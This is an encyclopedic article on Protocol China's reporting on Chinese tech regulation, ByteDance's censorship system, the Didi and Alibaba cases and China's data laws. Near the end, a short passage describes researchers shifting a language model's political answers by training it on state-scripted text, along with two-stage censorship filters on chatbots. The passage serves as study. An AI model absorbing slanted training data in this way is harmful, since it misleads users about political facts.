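# Protocol China and its reporting on Chinese tech crackdowns and algorithm regulation

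## What Protocol China was and how it worked

Protocol China was the China desk of Protocol, an American technology news site. The desk's weekly newsletter had the same name. The desk opened on January 27, 2021, under the label "Protocol | China", and reported in English on Chinese internet companies and the officials who regulate them. Protocol stopped publishing in November 2022, so the desk lasted 22 months at most. In that time the Chinese government fined several of the country's largest internet companies, passed a data security law and a privacy law, and introduced rules for the algorithms that choose what people see online.

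Robert Allbritton, who then owned the Washington news site Politico, launched Protocol in February 2020. He wanted to repeat in technology what Politico had done in politics. Oliver Darcy of CNN, in *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter*, recalls that Allbritton spoke in 2019 of a site at least as big as Politico. The business plan also looked similar to Politico's. Columbia Journalism Review's *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions* (2020) describes a mix of advertising and expensive subscriptions. Eleven weeks after the launch, during the pandemic, Protocol laid off 13 people. Nieman Lab (2020) counted 35 names on its staff page that day.

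By the end of that year, Protocol had about 30 employees and was planning to grow again. Its president, Tammy Wincup, said in Digiday's *One year in, Protocol is starting to move on its global expansion* that the site would cover China, business software and financial technology in depth. She argued that American technology companies were watching China closely and needed original reporting with sources inside the country, as well as data analysis to identify trends. China also suited a site that covered the overlap of technology and politics, because Chinese technology firms had close ties to their government.

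According to Talking Biz News, the launch announcement promised coverage of how China's biggest internet firms "think and make decisions", their relations with the government, and what both meant for American companies. It listed Chinese stocks, regulators, artificial intelligence and the "BATH" companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) among the main subjects. David Wertime ran the desk as executive director. He had started Politico's China Watcher newsletter the year before. He had earlier co-founded Tea Leaf Nation, a website that followed Chinese social media, according to Peace Corps Worldwide's *David Wertime (China) new Editorial Director for China for POLITICO*. Wincup called the desk the largest investment a Western newsroom had yet made in Chinese tech coverage, which is a big claim for a team that began with two reporters and a research director under Wertime, even with three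 more jobs open.

The coverage centered on platform companies, whose online services connect large numbers of users, sellers or workers: Alibaba in shopping, Didi in ride-hailing and ByteDance in short video. These companies depend on recommendation algorithms, software that selects, ranks or pushes content, goods, prices or work orders to users. Two regulators matter most here. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) polices competition and market conduct, including monopolies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is responsible for online content and data. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC to an office that the government set up within the propaganda system in 2011 to manage online content. Laws of 2016 and 2021 extended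 its powers to cybersecurity, data security and privacy. Since 2018 it has been directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee, as one institution with both a party name and a state name. It publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure, apart from its leaders' names and short biographies, so anyone trying to explain how Chinese regulators reach decisions had to work without that information.

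### The newsletter and the data service

From the start, Protocol China planned to offer both journalism and a data service. The journalism was free to read on the site and in the newsletter, and Protocol meant to sell the data service.

Clara Wang, the desk's lead data scientist from January to November 2021, wrote the fullest account of the second. *Protocol China Data Analyses and Articles* (Wang, 2021) describes a subscription platform for following China's tech industry, built on information that was already public but mostly in Chinese. Wang first looked for usable sources, then wrote scrapers, programs that copy data from web pages. The scrapers ran on rented Amazon servers and collected records that Wang cleaned, translated into English and turned into charts. Subscribers were to see the result as an interactive dashboard. Building a working prototype took five months.

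The updating never stopped after that, and Wang also wrote two English-language research reports a month from the same Chinese data. An intern, a Protocol product manager and, later, a data engineer helped with what Wang calls "a tremendous amount of work". The account does not name the sources or explain how anyone checked the translations, so it is now hard to judge how good the data were.

The free coverage used the same methods. Wang wrote a launch-day article on TC260, the Chinese committee that sets national standards on information security. Wang gathered and translated the data, interviewed several experts and finished the piece two and a half weeks after starting the job. Wang and the reporter Shen Lu later wrote an article that used scraped records to examine technology companies listing on Shanghai's Star Market. Wang also contributed a short newsletter item every week.

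Wang says the intended clients were investors and the government affairs practitioners whom companies employ to follow and deal with regulators. Both stand to gain or lose money depending on what a Chinese agency does next, and neither can easily read a committee's membership list or a stock exchange filing in Chinese. Politico already served similar customers. Columbia Journalism Review credits much of Politico's steady profit to high-end subscriptions for lobbyists and others who follow Washington closely, while most of its articles stayed free. Wincup told Digiday that Protocol intended to use the same model, and that the China desk was an early sign of the subscription products to come.

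This partly explains the choice of subjects. A standards committee matters to companies that sell software in China because their future obligations first appear there in draft, though it is not an obvious lead story for general readers. The stock market piece served investors in the same way.

But the client list does not explain everything the desk published. On Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk podcast, Lu discussed Mandarin-language rooms on the audio app Clubhouse, the feminist movement in China, misogynist content on the video site Bilibili and the difficulties women face working at large Chinese tech firms. Another Protocol article covered the closure of LESDO, a dating app for lesbians, in October 2021. The China Project's *Chinese LGBTQ dating apps, past and present* (2022) relays the article's argument that queer women in China look more for lasting relationships and connections than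 for hookups, and can find them elsewhere, such as in groups on the social site Douban. This reads as reporting on how people live with technology, though an investor might also have used it. Academics also followed the desk's subject through Protocol, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *China Information Operations Newsletters* pointed readers to Protocol reports in December 2021.

It is doubtful that anyone ever paid for the data. In January 2022, almost a year after the launch and two months after Wang had left, Protocol was still "100% ad-supported", according to an Axios report that Nieman Lab (2022) excerpted. Subscriptions and professional services were a "long-term ambition". This suggests the data service earned no subscription income in its first year, and no later report mentions any. Advertising paid for the China desk, and Protocol's advertisers were largely technology companies.

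### The reporters

Zeyi Yang joined just before the launch. According to *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology* (Roush, 2021), he had a degree from Peking University and a master's in journalism and international affairs from Columbia. He then wrote about startups and entrepreneurs as a fellow at Rest of World. He had also arranged and interpreted interviews with Wuhan residents for reporters at other publications.

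Shen Lu, the other founding reporter, had previously worked for CNN, Foreign Policy and the South China Morning Post, among others. She covered the intersection of technology, politics and society, and her best-preserved article is a former ByteDance employee's first-person account of building censorship tools. Lu also wrote the newsletter (Ahmed, 2022, *WSJ hires Lu to cover Chinese tech*).

Lu's departure is therefore important for dating the newsletter. She had moved to The Wall Street Journal by the end of March 2022, and by the middle of the year Yang's byline was also appearing elsewhere. The public record does not show who wrote the newsletter after Lu, if anyone did, or when the last issue went out. The latest it could have ended is the Tuesday in November 2022 when Protocol's management announced the closure. According to Darcy, every newsletter except the flagship, Source Code,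 was to stop after that day.

Both reporters continued to cover Chinese technology. Hickey (2025) reported in *Numlock Sunday* that Yang became the China reporter of MIT Technology Review, where his beat included semiconductors, electric cars and generative AI, and that in August 2025 he and Louise Matsakis were starting a WIRED newsletter called Made in China. Lu covered technology and society in China for The Wall Street Journal until the paper laid her off in September 2025.

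### Why Protocol closed

Allbritton agreed in late August 2021 to sell Politico, and Protocol with it, to the German publisher Axel Springer. The price was reportedly more than a billion dollars, about five times Politico's annual revenue. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Allbritton had concluded a global media company could grow the sites better than his family business. The deal closed in October, and Protocol, which had run independently of Politico, became part of Politico Media Group.

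At first, Protocol seemed set to expand with its new owner's money. Axios' *Protocol launches new expansion after Axel Springer takeover* (2022) reported plans for 25 new positions, which would have brought the staff to about 80 by the end of the year. Protocol then had 40 people in its newsroom and 15 on its business team. About 200,000 people had signed up for at least one of its eight newsletters, and Ahmed (2022), in *Tech news site Protocol expanding with 25 new positions*, reports that the audience was split roughly equally between business, technology and policy. Bennett Richardson, who had succeeded Wincup as president, told The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, that revenue was up 150%.

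That growth started from a small base. According to Axios figures cited by Roush in *Protocol revenue was declining in 2022, below projections*, revenue was $2.1 million in 2020 and $5.4 million in 2021. The forecast for 2022 was over $13 million, which assumed that sales would multiply almost as fast as they had the year before. Instead, revenue fell to $4.8 million. Protocol had about 60 employees, so this came to $80,000 per employee to cover salaries and all other costs, and the site was losing a significant amount of money.

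People familiar with the decision told Darcy that a weak advertising market, especially among technology companies, had worsened the usual troubles of a young publication. A subscription business, which Protocol had put off, might have limited the damage. Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, told staff that management had considered keeping Protocol as a separate company or folding it into another Axel Springer brand, according to the memo in Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter*. Management chose to close the site and steer its readers and advertisers toward Politico's own technology coverage. Neither Darcy nor Axios mentions the China desk or pressure from Beijing as a reason.

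### What survives

The site published its last stories that same week in November 2022, and Source Code continued for a few more weeks. Protocol China's surviving work is scattered. Wang's page links to archived copies of two articles, one on TC260 and one on the Star Market. The website gwern.net has a full copy of Lu's *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*, which came out on February 18, 2021, according to a partial repost in Machine Learning Times. Protocol's farewell notice appears farther down the gwern.net page, so this copy dates from the site's last days or later and shows the article as it stood then, 21 months after publication.

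The originals are harder to reach. A forum post that quotes the article *Interview with an engineer from ByteDance's censorship machine* shows "404 Not Found" in place of a link preview, though this is weak evidence by itself because previews fail for many reasons. Other articles survive only in other people's summaries, like the one on LESDO, or as entries in reading lists. The data service is the least well preserved. Wang's page has a picture of the dashboard on a laptop screen, but not the underlying records or any of the twice-monthly reports.

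## Reporting on censorship and public opinion on Chinese platforms

ByteDance runs Douyin, the mainland Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. Users and outside publishers supply most of the content on both, which exposes the company to legal risk. The Chinese government can hold a company liable for illegal posts even if the company did not know they were illegal, according to Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship*, a study for the online magazine ChinaFile. In Lu's February 2021 article, a former employee whom she calls Li An describes how ByteDance managed that risk. Li An worked on a central technology team that built tools for content moderators, who review posts and remove those that break the rules.

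### How ByteDance screened a livestream

Nobody can review a livestream before it goes out. According to Li An, ByteDance therefore used software to transcribe every audio clip. Algorithms then estimated whether the stream was risky enough for a person to monitor. They compared the transcript with a long, constantly updated list of sensitive words, dates and names, and also used natural language processing models, which analyze the wording of a passage instead of only looking for matches.

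If a speaker used a sensitive term, the software sent a moderator the original clip and a transcript showing where the term appeared. The moderator then decided what to do, and could end the stream and suspend or delete the account. Li An's job was to make the moderators faster. One of the team's tools let a moderator submit a video clip and search ByteDance's database for similar ones.

How strictly ByteDance screened content depended on the user and the date. Before politically sensitive dates, such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the company issued special lists of terms. It assigned moderators to certain influencers' channels to prevent mistaken deletions. A white list exempted state media, government agencies and a few extremely popular influencers from all censorship.

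Orders from the CAC, sometimes more than 100 a day, went to ByteDance's Content Quality Center, which oversaw moderation inside China. The center wrote the guidelines and told teams how to apply each order to new and old posts. It also dealt with the managers of the "bases" in Tianjin, Chengdu, Jinan and other cities, where about 20,000 moderators worked, some of them contractors. The product and engineering teams behind the moderation tools had 150 to 200 people.

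Political speech made up a tiny share of what the moderators deleted. Most of it was pornography, swearing, graphic images, unauthorized sales and copyright violations. But missing a political post could bring heavy government scrutiny, which Li An calls "a life-and-death matter" for the company. Staff were nervous whenever the system went down, even for a few minutes.

That fear also explains why, according to the article, several bases asked Li An's team for an algorithm that would detect when a Douyin user spoke Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, and cut off the stream automatically. The moderators did not understand Uyghur, and they already warned people who spoke languages or dialects they could not follow to switch to Mandarin, cutting them off if they refused, whatever they were saying. Automating this would have spared moderators the blame for missing something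 that officials might call separatism or terrorism. The team's reasons for declining were practical: it had too little Uyghur speech data, and moderators already watched the most popular streams closely.

### How well the account holds up

All of this comes from one unnamed person whose knowledge ends in 2020. Li An's team had no direct contact with regulators or moderators, so Li An is a better source on the software than on the CAC. The figure of 100 directives a day was probably second-hand. Lu's article includes no comment from ByteDance.

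A second former employee, Zeng Jiajun, told AFP in October 2022 that he had worked on ByteDance's automated filters, and he described the same sequence of transcription, flagging and human review. Like Li An, he also said that he lost his Weibo account around the death of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who had warned about COVID-19, and he compared ByteDance's position to walking a tightrope. The two accounts are too similar to count as independent confirmation. Zeng did add that the software examined images, and that pictures of tanks, candles and yellow umbrellas were always forbidden.

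The US securities filing for 2020 from Huya, a livestreaming company that is not part of Li An's story, provides better support. The filing, which Batke and Edelson quote, describes software that compares sound, images and text with databases in real time and passes material to a manual screening team. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors in such filings, so this is good evidence that the two-stage design was real and that ByteDance was not the only company using it.

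The number of moderators is also plausible. In 2018, ByteDance's founder promised to increase the number of censors from 6,000 to 10,000, according to The New Yorker's *Why China Cracked Down on the Social-Media Giant Bytedance*. Moderators make up more than 20 percent of ByteDance's workforce of over 100,000, according to ChinaFile's introduction to its translation of a 2024 interview with a moderator at another company. China Books Review (2026) confirms that ByteDance set up censorship operations in Tianjin, where it could cheaply hire graduates of nearby universities.

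Li An's description of the CAC needs further qualification. Regulators do send detailed orders. In August 2023, for example, they told platforms to delete a band's lyrics, videos, hashtags and merchandise but leave criticism of the band online. However, studies have repeatedly found that keyword lists differ between companies, so Batke and Edelson conclude that companies write most of their own. This helps the government, because a company cannot excuse a missed post by pointing to an official list. The CAC also checks how well platforms censor. In 2020 it hired a state research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and measure how they responded.

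The social scientist Blake Miller studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, a microblogging site, and found that platforms sometimes ignored censorship directives when deleting posts would have hurt their business. ByteDance protected influencers from mistaken deletion, which looks like a milder response to the same commercial interest.

Nobody has independently confirmed the request for a Uyghur detector, but there is good evidence that Douyin cut off livestreams in languages its moderators could not understand. In April 2020, ten months before Lu's article, TechNode's *Douyin is suspending Cantonese speakers on its livestreaming app* (2020) reported that a streamer in Guangzhou had received three ten-minute suspensions in three weeks. Douyin gave "using language that cannot be recognized" as the reason for one of them and urged him to speak Mandarin. ByteDance replied that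 it did not yet fully support Cantonese, and told the South China Morning Post that the problem was content, not language. Both answers fit Li An's explanation that moderators cut off streams they could not check.

Complaints continued after the promises to fix the problem. *China's version of TikTok reportedly judges Cantonese* (Gordon, 2022) describes new ones, two and a half years later, about the same kind of message. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese social media giant Douyin pulls plug on live-streams in Cantonese* cites one streamer who said in a video that Douyin still allowed the speech of Chengdu, Chongqing and the northeast, all much closer to Mandarin. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, so a shortage of possible moderators can hardly be the whole explanation. By 2024, Tibetan users were complaining that Douyin deleted even nonpolitical posts in their language, according to Radio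 Free Asia's *No TokTok in Tibetan*.

ByteDance's closest response to Li An's account came in disputes about TikTok. Li An said that in early 2020 the team's technology supported moderation in China and abroad, including on TikTok. In 2023, Forbes reported on word lists from a ByteDance moderation tool, including one titled "TikTok audio sensitive words in Tibet region", according to Washington Examiner's *TikTok parent company monitors ‘sensitive words,’ including Uyghurs and Trump*. A ByteDance spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool for TikTok was "completely separate" from those for mainland China. This amounts to an acknowledgment that ByteDance uses keyword tools in China, but it does not establish whether the tools were separate in early 2020. The US Justice Department later told a court much the same about ByteDance's use of such tools in China, and said that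 some of the policies in a word-based tool might have applied to TikTok users elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024).

Li An says little about censorship that users cannot see. Weibo began hiding some posts from everyone but their authors as early as 2012, and by 2023 many popular Chinese services removed material without telling anyone, leaving users to guess. *The Virtual Jail* (Shen and Haimson, 2025) describes queer Douyin creators who suspected the platform of suppressing their videos, but users cannot easily tell a suppressed video from an unpopular one.

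### A harassment campaign and a flood

Zeyi Yang's report of April 9, 2021, examined posts that platforms left up during nationalist campaigns against individuals. One target was Vicky Xu, a journalist and researcher in Australia who had studied forced labor among Uyghurs. Yang argued that the government no longer needed to pay people for scripted posts because it had learned to stir up real anger, often through misogyny. He said ordinary users then trolled the targets and published their private details for free. China Digital Times' *CDT Weekly, April 2-9* quotes this argument.

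Yang's best example appears in a long extract at China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship. In October 2020 an account called Fanchen Jun posted a two-minute video about Xu on Douyin and its rival Kuaishou, calling her findings invented and warning that "a shameful life awaits her". The account was labeled independent media, but Yang found a post by a Chongqing court that identified its operator as a low-level propaganda official at a local prison. The account had 10 million followers across the two apps. In February 2021 it published 292 videos on Kuaishou, more than ten a day, and drew 391 million views. The video about Xu had reached 19 million views.

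The court's post is strong evidence of who ran the account, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing ordered the attack. The pattern of deletions is more telling. Weibo searches for Xu's name together with "Uyghur" or "Nike" returned nothing, so users could not easily find out what she had written, while the abuse stayed up. Global Voices' *Chinese state media instrumental in smear campaign* (2021) describes a similar case that spring, in which researchers at Doublethink Lab found that state media had helped drive a campaign against the wife of a former US diplomat. China's Foreign Ministry denied any state involvement and said that Chinese users were free to express their opinions.

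Fanchen Jun was unusual in one respect, because local governments' videos on Douyin deal more with everyday virtue than with nationalism, according to research summarized in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*. These videos also attract more likes and comments than central government videos, so it is less surprising that a prison official outperformed national institutions. According to PEN America's *Vicky Xu*, Xu moved to Taiwan in 2024 and left social media after further harassment, including fake nude photos.

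In July 2021, three months after Yang's report, users organized to help people caught in floods in Henan province. A college student created a shared spreadsheet on Tencent Docs where trapped people could leave their location and contact details. Lu's *Chinese web users are writing a new playbook for disaster response* describes how volunteers added rescue teams, shelters, places to charge phones and online medical advice. At times more than 200 people were editing it at once. The South China Morning Post's *Henan floods* independently reported that volunteers also checked the entries.

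Lu reports over 2.5 million visits, while Tencent's *People Turn to Technology to Help Victims of Devastating Flood* reports around 2.5 million people in the first 24 hours. These figures aren't equivalent, since one person can visit many times, and neither measures how many people the spreadsheet helped to rescue. But the spreadsheet was clearly useful enough that officials wanted to be associated with it. Henan Provincial Government's *College Student Uses Spreadsheet to Save Lives* (2021) called it "a bridge over troubled waters".

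Censors also deleted posts about the flood. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview, who worked for a company that runs a major search engine, lists posts about the floods in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, among the deletions he felt guilty about, though he does not say what they contained. His account suggests that Lu's flood report gives an incomplete picture of users' power. People could build a rescue service within hours on a private company's software, and the state praised them for it, but they did not control which other posts about the disaster stayed online. As with the attacks on Xu, users were responsible for most of the activity, but platforms and officials decided what could spread.

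### Automated censorship in 2025 and 2026

Much of the process Li An described is still in place. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview said that software removes a lot of material before people see it, and that he reported new code words so that the software could block them too. He thought people remained necessary because meaning depends on context. His company allowed "concentration camp" by itself, for example, but not next to "Xinjiang". Batke and Edelson report, apparently from the same interview, that frontline reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is less than three seconds per item. They also cite a study of job advertisements from 2015 to 2022 that found no sign that better technology had significantly affected the hiring of censors.

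Large language models could reduce the need for human reviewers because they can judge a whole passage in context. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts for teaching such a model to recognize sensitive material. The leak is evidence that someone was building this kind of classifier, but it doesn't show how widely anyone uses it.

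In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against content that spreads hostility and pessimism, including in livestreams, comments and hashtags. Pessimism is hard to detect with a list of banned words. Within a week, platforms had removed four influencers despite their tens of millions of followers each, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). It is unknown whether any of them had ever had the kind of protection Li An described.

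Automation has been less effective against harassment. Caixin Global (2025) reports that after a case of bullying among celebrity fans, Weibo banned 147 accounts and removed 451 posts exposing private information. Platforms relied on AI moderation tools but still struggled with subtler abuse that broke no clear rule.

The larger change since 2021 is that companies now have to censor what their own software writes. Batke and Edelson describe two stages. Developers first restrict what a chatbot learns or train it to give approved answers. A separate filter then checks both the user's questions and the chatbot's replies during the conversation, much as ByteDance's software checked a livestream. Because of this filter, DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes gave an answer and deleted it seconds later. Running the same model on a foreign server avoids the filter but not the effects of the training, so some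 answers are still censored or slanted.

Chinese state messaging can also affect models that no Chinese company controls. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a language model on text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 examples it described the country as democratic. The researchers could not repeat this with commercial American models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 68.8 percent of the time. This is consistent with state text in the training data shifting the answers, but without access to that data, the researchers could not rule out other differences between the two languages as the cause.

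## The 2021 crackdown on platform companies and the data-security laws

Chinese internet companies had long been required to censor content. From late 2020, regulators also targeted how these companies lent money, treated merchants, handled data and raised capital. By September 2021 the government had taken more than 50 actions against technology firms, costing investors $1 trillion. *China Information Operations Newsletter 10 September 2021* (2021), from Oxford University's Programme on Democracy and Technology (DemTech), cites The Economist for these figures.

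### Ant, Alibaba and the tutoring companies

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment app Alipay, was about to hold the world's largest initial public offering, worth $37 billion. In late October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech in Shanghai that compared China's banks to pawnshops. Within a week, according to Fortune (2020), regulators called Ma in and tightened the rules on Ant's capital and lending. Their draft rules would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they issued jointly with a bank. Ant had kept only about 2 percent of its loans on its own books.

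The Shanghai Stock Exchange then suspended the listing two days before trading was to start. The Star's *Here’s how Ant can rise again after IPO shock* (2020) gives the stated reason as a "change in regulatory environment", meaning that regulators had changed the rules. Ant lost the offering but was not fined at this stage.

Other companies responded by withdrawing applications to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and Shenzhen's ChiNext, two exchanges for young technology firms. Reuters counted more than 100 such companies by April 2021, according to The Star's *Chinese tech start-ups pull IPO plans as Beijing tightens scrutiny* (2021). China Economic Review's *Chinese tech groups scrap IPOs at record pace after Ant listing pulled* cites a Financial Times finding that 76 STAR applications were suspended in March alone, more than twice February's number. Protocol China studied the same market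 in the article by Wang and Lu, but Wang describes the method and not the findings.

SAMR, the antitrust regulator, brought a more conventional case against Alibaba. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and SAMR found that Alibaba had stopped merchants from also selling on rival sites. In April 2021, after an investigation of less than four months, it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of the company's 2019 domestic sales. A later fine against the food-delivery company Meituan brought the total for the two to $3.3 billion, according to *Agility Over Stability* (Angela Zhang, 2022). American and European regulators were also bringing cases against large platforms, so this action looks the least specific to China.

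The damage to tutoring companies was far worse. On July 24, 2021, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "double reduction" policy to cut homework and after-school classes. It took effect the same day, according to WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021). Companies teaching the core school curriculum had to register as non-profits by the end of the year, and officials would license no new ones, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *China launches education industry reforms* (2021). The companies could no longer sell shares to the public or accept foreign capital. Although the policy was a set of "opinions" rather than a statute and imposed no fine, it ended the industry's business model.

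Protocol's article on tutoring noted that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party body that normally investigates corrupt officials, had publicly criticized the online tutoring market and called for more oversight to "prevent a messy capital bloodbath". DemTech's *China Information Operations Newsletter 3 August 2021* (2021) quotes the phrase, citing Protocol. The commission had already published an article on online education and the "vortex of capital" in January, according to Pandaily's *From Gold Rush to Minefield*.

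American business coverage of the same event began with the stock market. *China's new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits* (Chandler, 2021) described a third day of falling shares and investors "stunned" by the severity of the rules. Both versions are accurate, but Protocol's is more useful for anticipating the next case because it shows that a powerful party body had complained six months earlier. The Korea Times' *Why China cracked down on education* (2021) also reported the commission's warning, along with earlier limits on livestreamed lessons, a new supervision department at the education ministry in June and criticism from Xi Jinping in 2018. By late August Protocol was covering the people who lost work, in an article ThePrint lists as "English tutors loved teaching kids in China. Now Beijing won't let them".

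### Didi's New York listing

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York at the end of June 2021. According to DigiChina, it may have gone ahead after the CAC, the internet regulator, asked it to wait for a cybersecurity review. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened its first such review, citing possible risks to data and national security, and stopped Didi from registering new users.

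The order to remove Didi from app stores came soon afterward, for a different reason. The CAC accused the company of illegally collecting users' personal data, according to *China's powerful internet regulator flexes muscles with Didi probe* in Lincoln Daily News. The agency did not say at the time what data Didi had collected.

The legal basis for the review was weak. Under the rules then in force, the CAC could review purchases of equipment and services that might endanger cybersecurity, but Didi had only sold shares, and no Chinese law required it to get approval for that. On July 10, eight days after opening the review, the CAC proposed new rules that would cover such a case. Companies holding personal data on more than one million users would have to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. China has about a billion internet users, so almost any successful consumer app crosses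 that threshold. The requirement made the CAC what Koh (2021) called "an additional gatekeeper" in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 20 August 2021*. DigiChina describes the requirement as applying only to operators of critical infrastructure, but the final rules apply to online platforms generally. The CAC and 12 ministries issued them on December 28, 2021, according to Gong (2022) in *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*.

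ASPI's *Didi considers giving up control* cites Bloomberg and Reuters reports that Didi was considering giving up control of its most valuable data, possibly to a state-owned information security company. Didi's shareholders voted in May 2022 to leave the New York Stock Exchange, and the shares stopped trading there in June. The CAC fined Didi $1.2 billion in July.

By then the review had lasted more than a year, although the rules set a normal limit of 45 days, or three and a half months for contested cases. In a published Q&A, an unnamed CAC official listed many unlawful practices but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. It said even less about two other companies it began reviewing shortly after Didi. Those companies issued short statements saying they had fixed their security problems, but did not name the problems.

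DigiChina concludes that the CAC's motives may have been more political than technical. That seems fair, though political and technical motives are hard to separate here. A ride-hailing company has records of where millions of people go, including officials, and a government could reasonably worry that a foreign regulator might demand to see them. But the CAC never showed that the listing had exposed any such data.

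### What the two data laws require

The CAC said that Didi had broken three laws: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, the Data Security Law, and the Personal Information Protection Law. The government promulgated the Data Security Law on June 10, 2021, and put it into force on September 1. The Personal Information Protection Law followed on August 20 and took effect on November 1, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Neither of the two newer laws was in force when the review of Didi began, but both were by the time of the fine.

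The Data Security Law covers all data, including industrial records that contain no personal information. It classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do to the country. Companies that handle "important data" must appoint someone responsible for its security, assess the risks regularly and follow special rules before sending it abroad. A stricter category, "core data", covers national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Companies also need official approval before they give any data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

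The law leaves ministries and local governments to catalogue exactly which data are important, so a company could face the duty before it knew whether its data counted. It also sets up a national security review for data activities, and the outcome cannot be appealed.

The Personal Information Protection Law looks more like European privacy law. A company needs consent or another listed legal basis to process personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must let people see, correct and delete their records. According to a DigiChina analysis that DemTech cites, late changes to the bill added a ban on using automated decisions for price discrimination and stronger protection for children under 14. A few months later, the algorithm provisions also addressed automated pricing.

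The law applies to state agencies, but they need not tell people about data processing if doing so would hinder their duties. The CAC coordinates enforcement and decides much of what companies must do before exporting data. DigiChina notes that the law refers to what "CAC provisions" permit instead of using the standard term for binding ministry rules. This leaves the legal status of the CAC's own rules unclear.

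The Data Security Law caps fines at 10 million yuan, while the privacy law allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's revenue for the previous year. Didi's fine was about 8 billion yuan, or between 4 and 5 percent of its 2021 revenue, so nearly all of it must have come under the privacy law. The CAC justified the review on national security grounds, but it punished Didi mostly for violating users' privacy.

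With so much left open, companies look to technical standards to find out what regulators expect. The committee that writes them is TC260, which Wang covered in Protocol China's launch article more than four months before the Data Security Law passed. TC260's main standard on personal information dates from 2017 and has no legal force. In June 2026, the committee proposed amendments that would add requirements for AI governance. Li and Zhou (2026), in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, still expected the amendments to influence both compliance and enforcement. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI security with 89 member organizations, some of them with foreign investors, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

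In late 2021, Protocol also reported on a new "big data exchange" in Shanghai, a marketplace meant to help data contribute to economic growth, according to DemTech's *China Information Operations Newsletter 8 December 2021* (2021). The government was restricting the movement of data while trying to create a market in it. The two policies are compatible if officials decide which data companies may trade, though the arrangement may have drawbacks. The same newsletter cites a study by David Karpa and colleagues, who found that China's approach to big data and AI research harmed innovation overall.

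### Why the government acted

Observers in 2021 disagreed about the purpose of these measures, and some doubted that there was a single one. The China Project's *China’s Big Tech crackdown*, a timeline of the campaign, sorts the actions by ten agencies and seven official justifications, from financial risk to the burden on children. It also covers e-cigarettes. The analyst Kendra Schaefer, in AmCham China's *Crackdown or Reform?*, separates long-term programs on competition, foreign listings and data from social issues such as tutoring, which briefly took priority. She adds that Chinese officials call the campaigns reforms.

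The case for overdue regulation is strongest for Alibaba and tutoring. *A New Dimension to China's Tech Crackdown?* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) reports that Taisu Zhang, a law professor at Yale, called competition over education the "single biggest source of anxiety" in Chinese society. Officials also hoped that lowering the cost of raising children would persuade couples to have more. Seen this way, the tutoring rules looked like a "long-overdue course correction", Zhang told The Diplomat in *Why Did China Crack Down on Its Ed Tech Industry?* (2021). But a government can correct an industry without banning it from making a profit. In the same article, Xiaobo Lü of the University of Texas thought officials had also grown wary of private capital.

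The crackdown also involved political control. MERICS (2021), a German research institute on China, concluded that China's leaders had become comfortable with considerable economic damage for non-economic goals. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally stopped Ant's offering. The state also took small "golden share" stakes in private companies, at first mainly in producers of online content and later in a trucking platform, according to DemTech's *China Information Operations Newsletter 1 February 2022* (2022). The government would not need to own shares in companies just to fine them or enforce privacy rules.

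Data security explains the action against Didi better than it explains the other cases in the crackdown. Xi had called data an "essential and strategic resource", and MERICS noted that private companies were collecting more data on citizens than the government was. Ant also held a lot of financial data, but its regulators objected to how it lent money, and Alibaba was fined over its treatment of merchants.

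Others thought Beijing wanted to move money and talent out of consumer apps and into "hard tech" such as semiconductors and batteries. Chen Li, a strategist at Soochow Securities, described this as leaving the "U.S. road" to growth for a German one based on manufacturing. The commentator Ren Yi, who is sympathetic to the government, made a similar case, according to The China Project's *Editor’s note for Monday, August 2, 2021* (2021). The STAR Market did become a refuge for investors that summer, as Zhang Shidong reported in *Shanghai’s Star Market provides investors shelter*. But a few months earlier, closer scrutiny had led dozens of companies to drop their applications to STAR, which existed to fund hard tech. Either many of those applicants were weak or the plan was less coherent than its admirers believed.

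Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, offers a better explanation of the timing. She argues that China's leaders are powerful generalists who leave the details to specialized regulators. While the leaders were promoting innovation, regulators avoided anything that might slow growth, companies lobbied for lenient treatment, and censorship muted public complaints, so the leaders were slow to learn of problems. When the problems began to threaten social stability, the leaders intervened, and agencies at every level rushed to look tough. Courts were too weak to restrain them.

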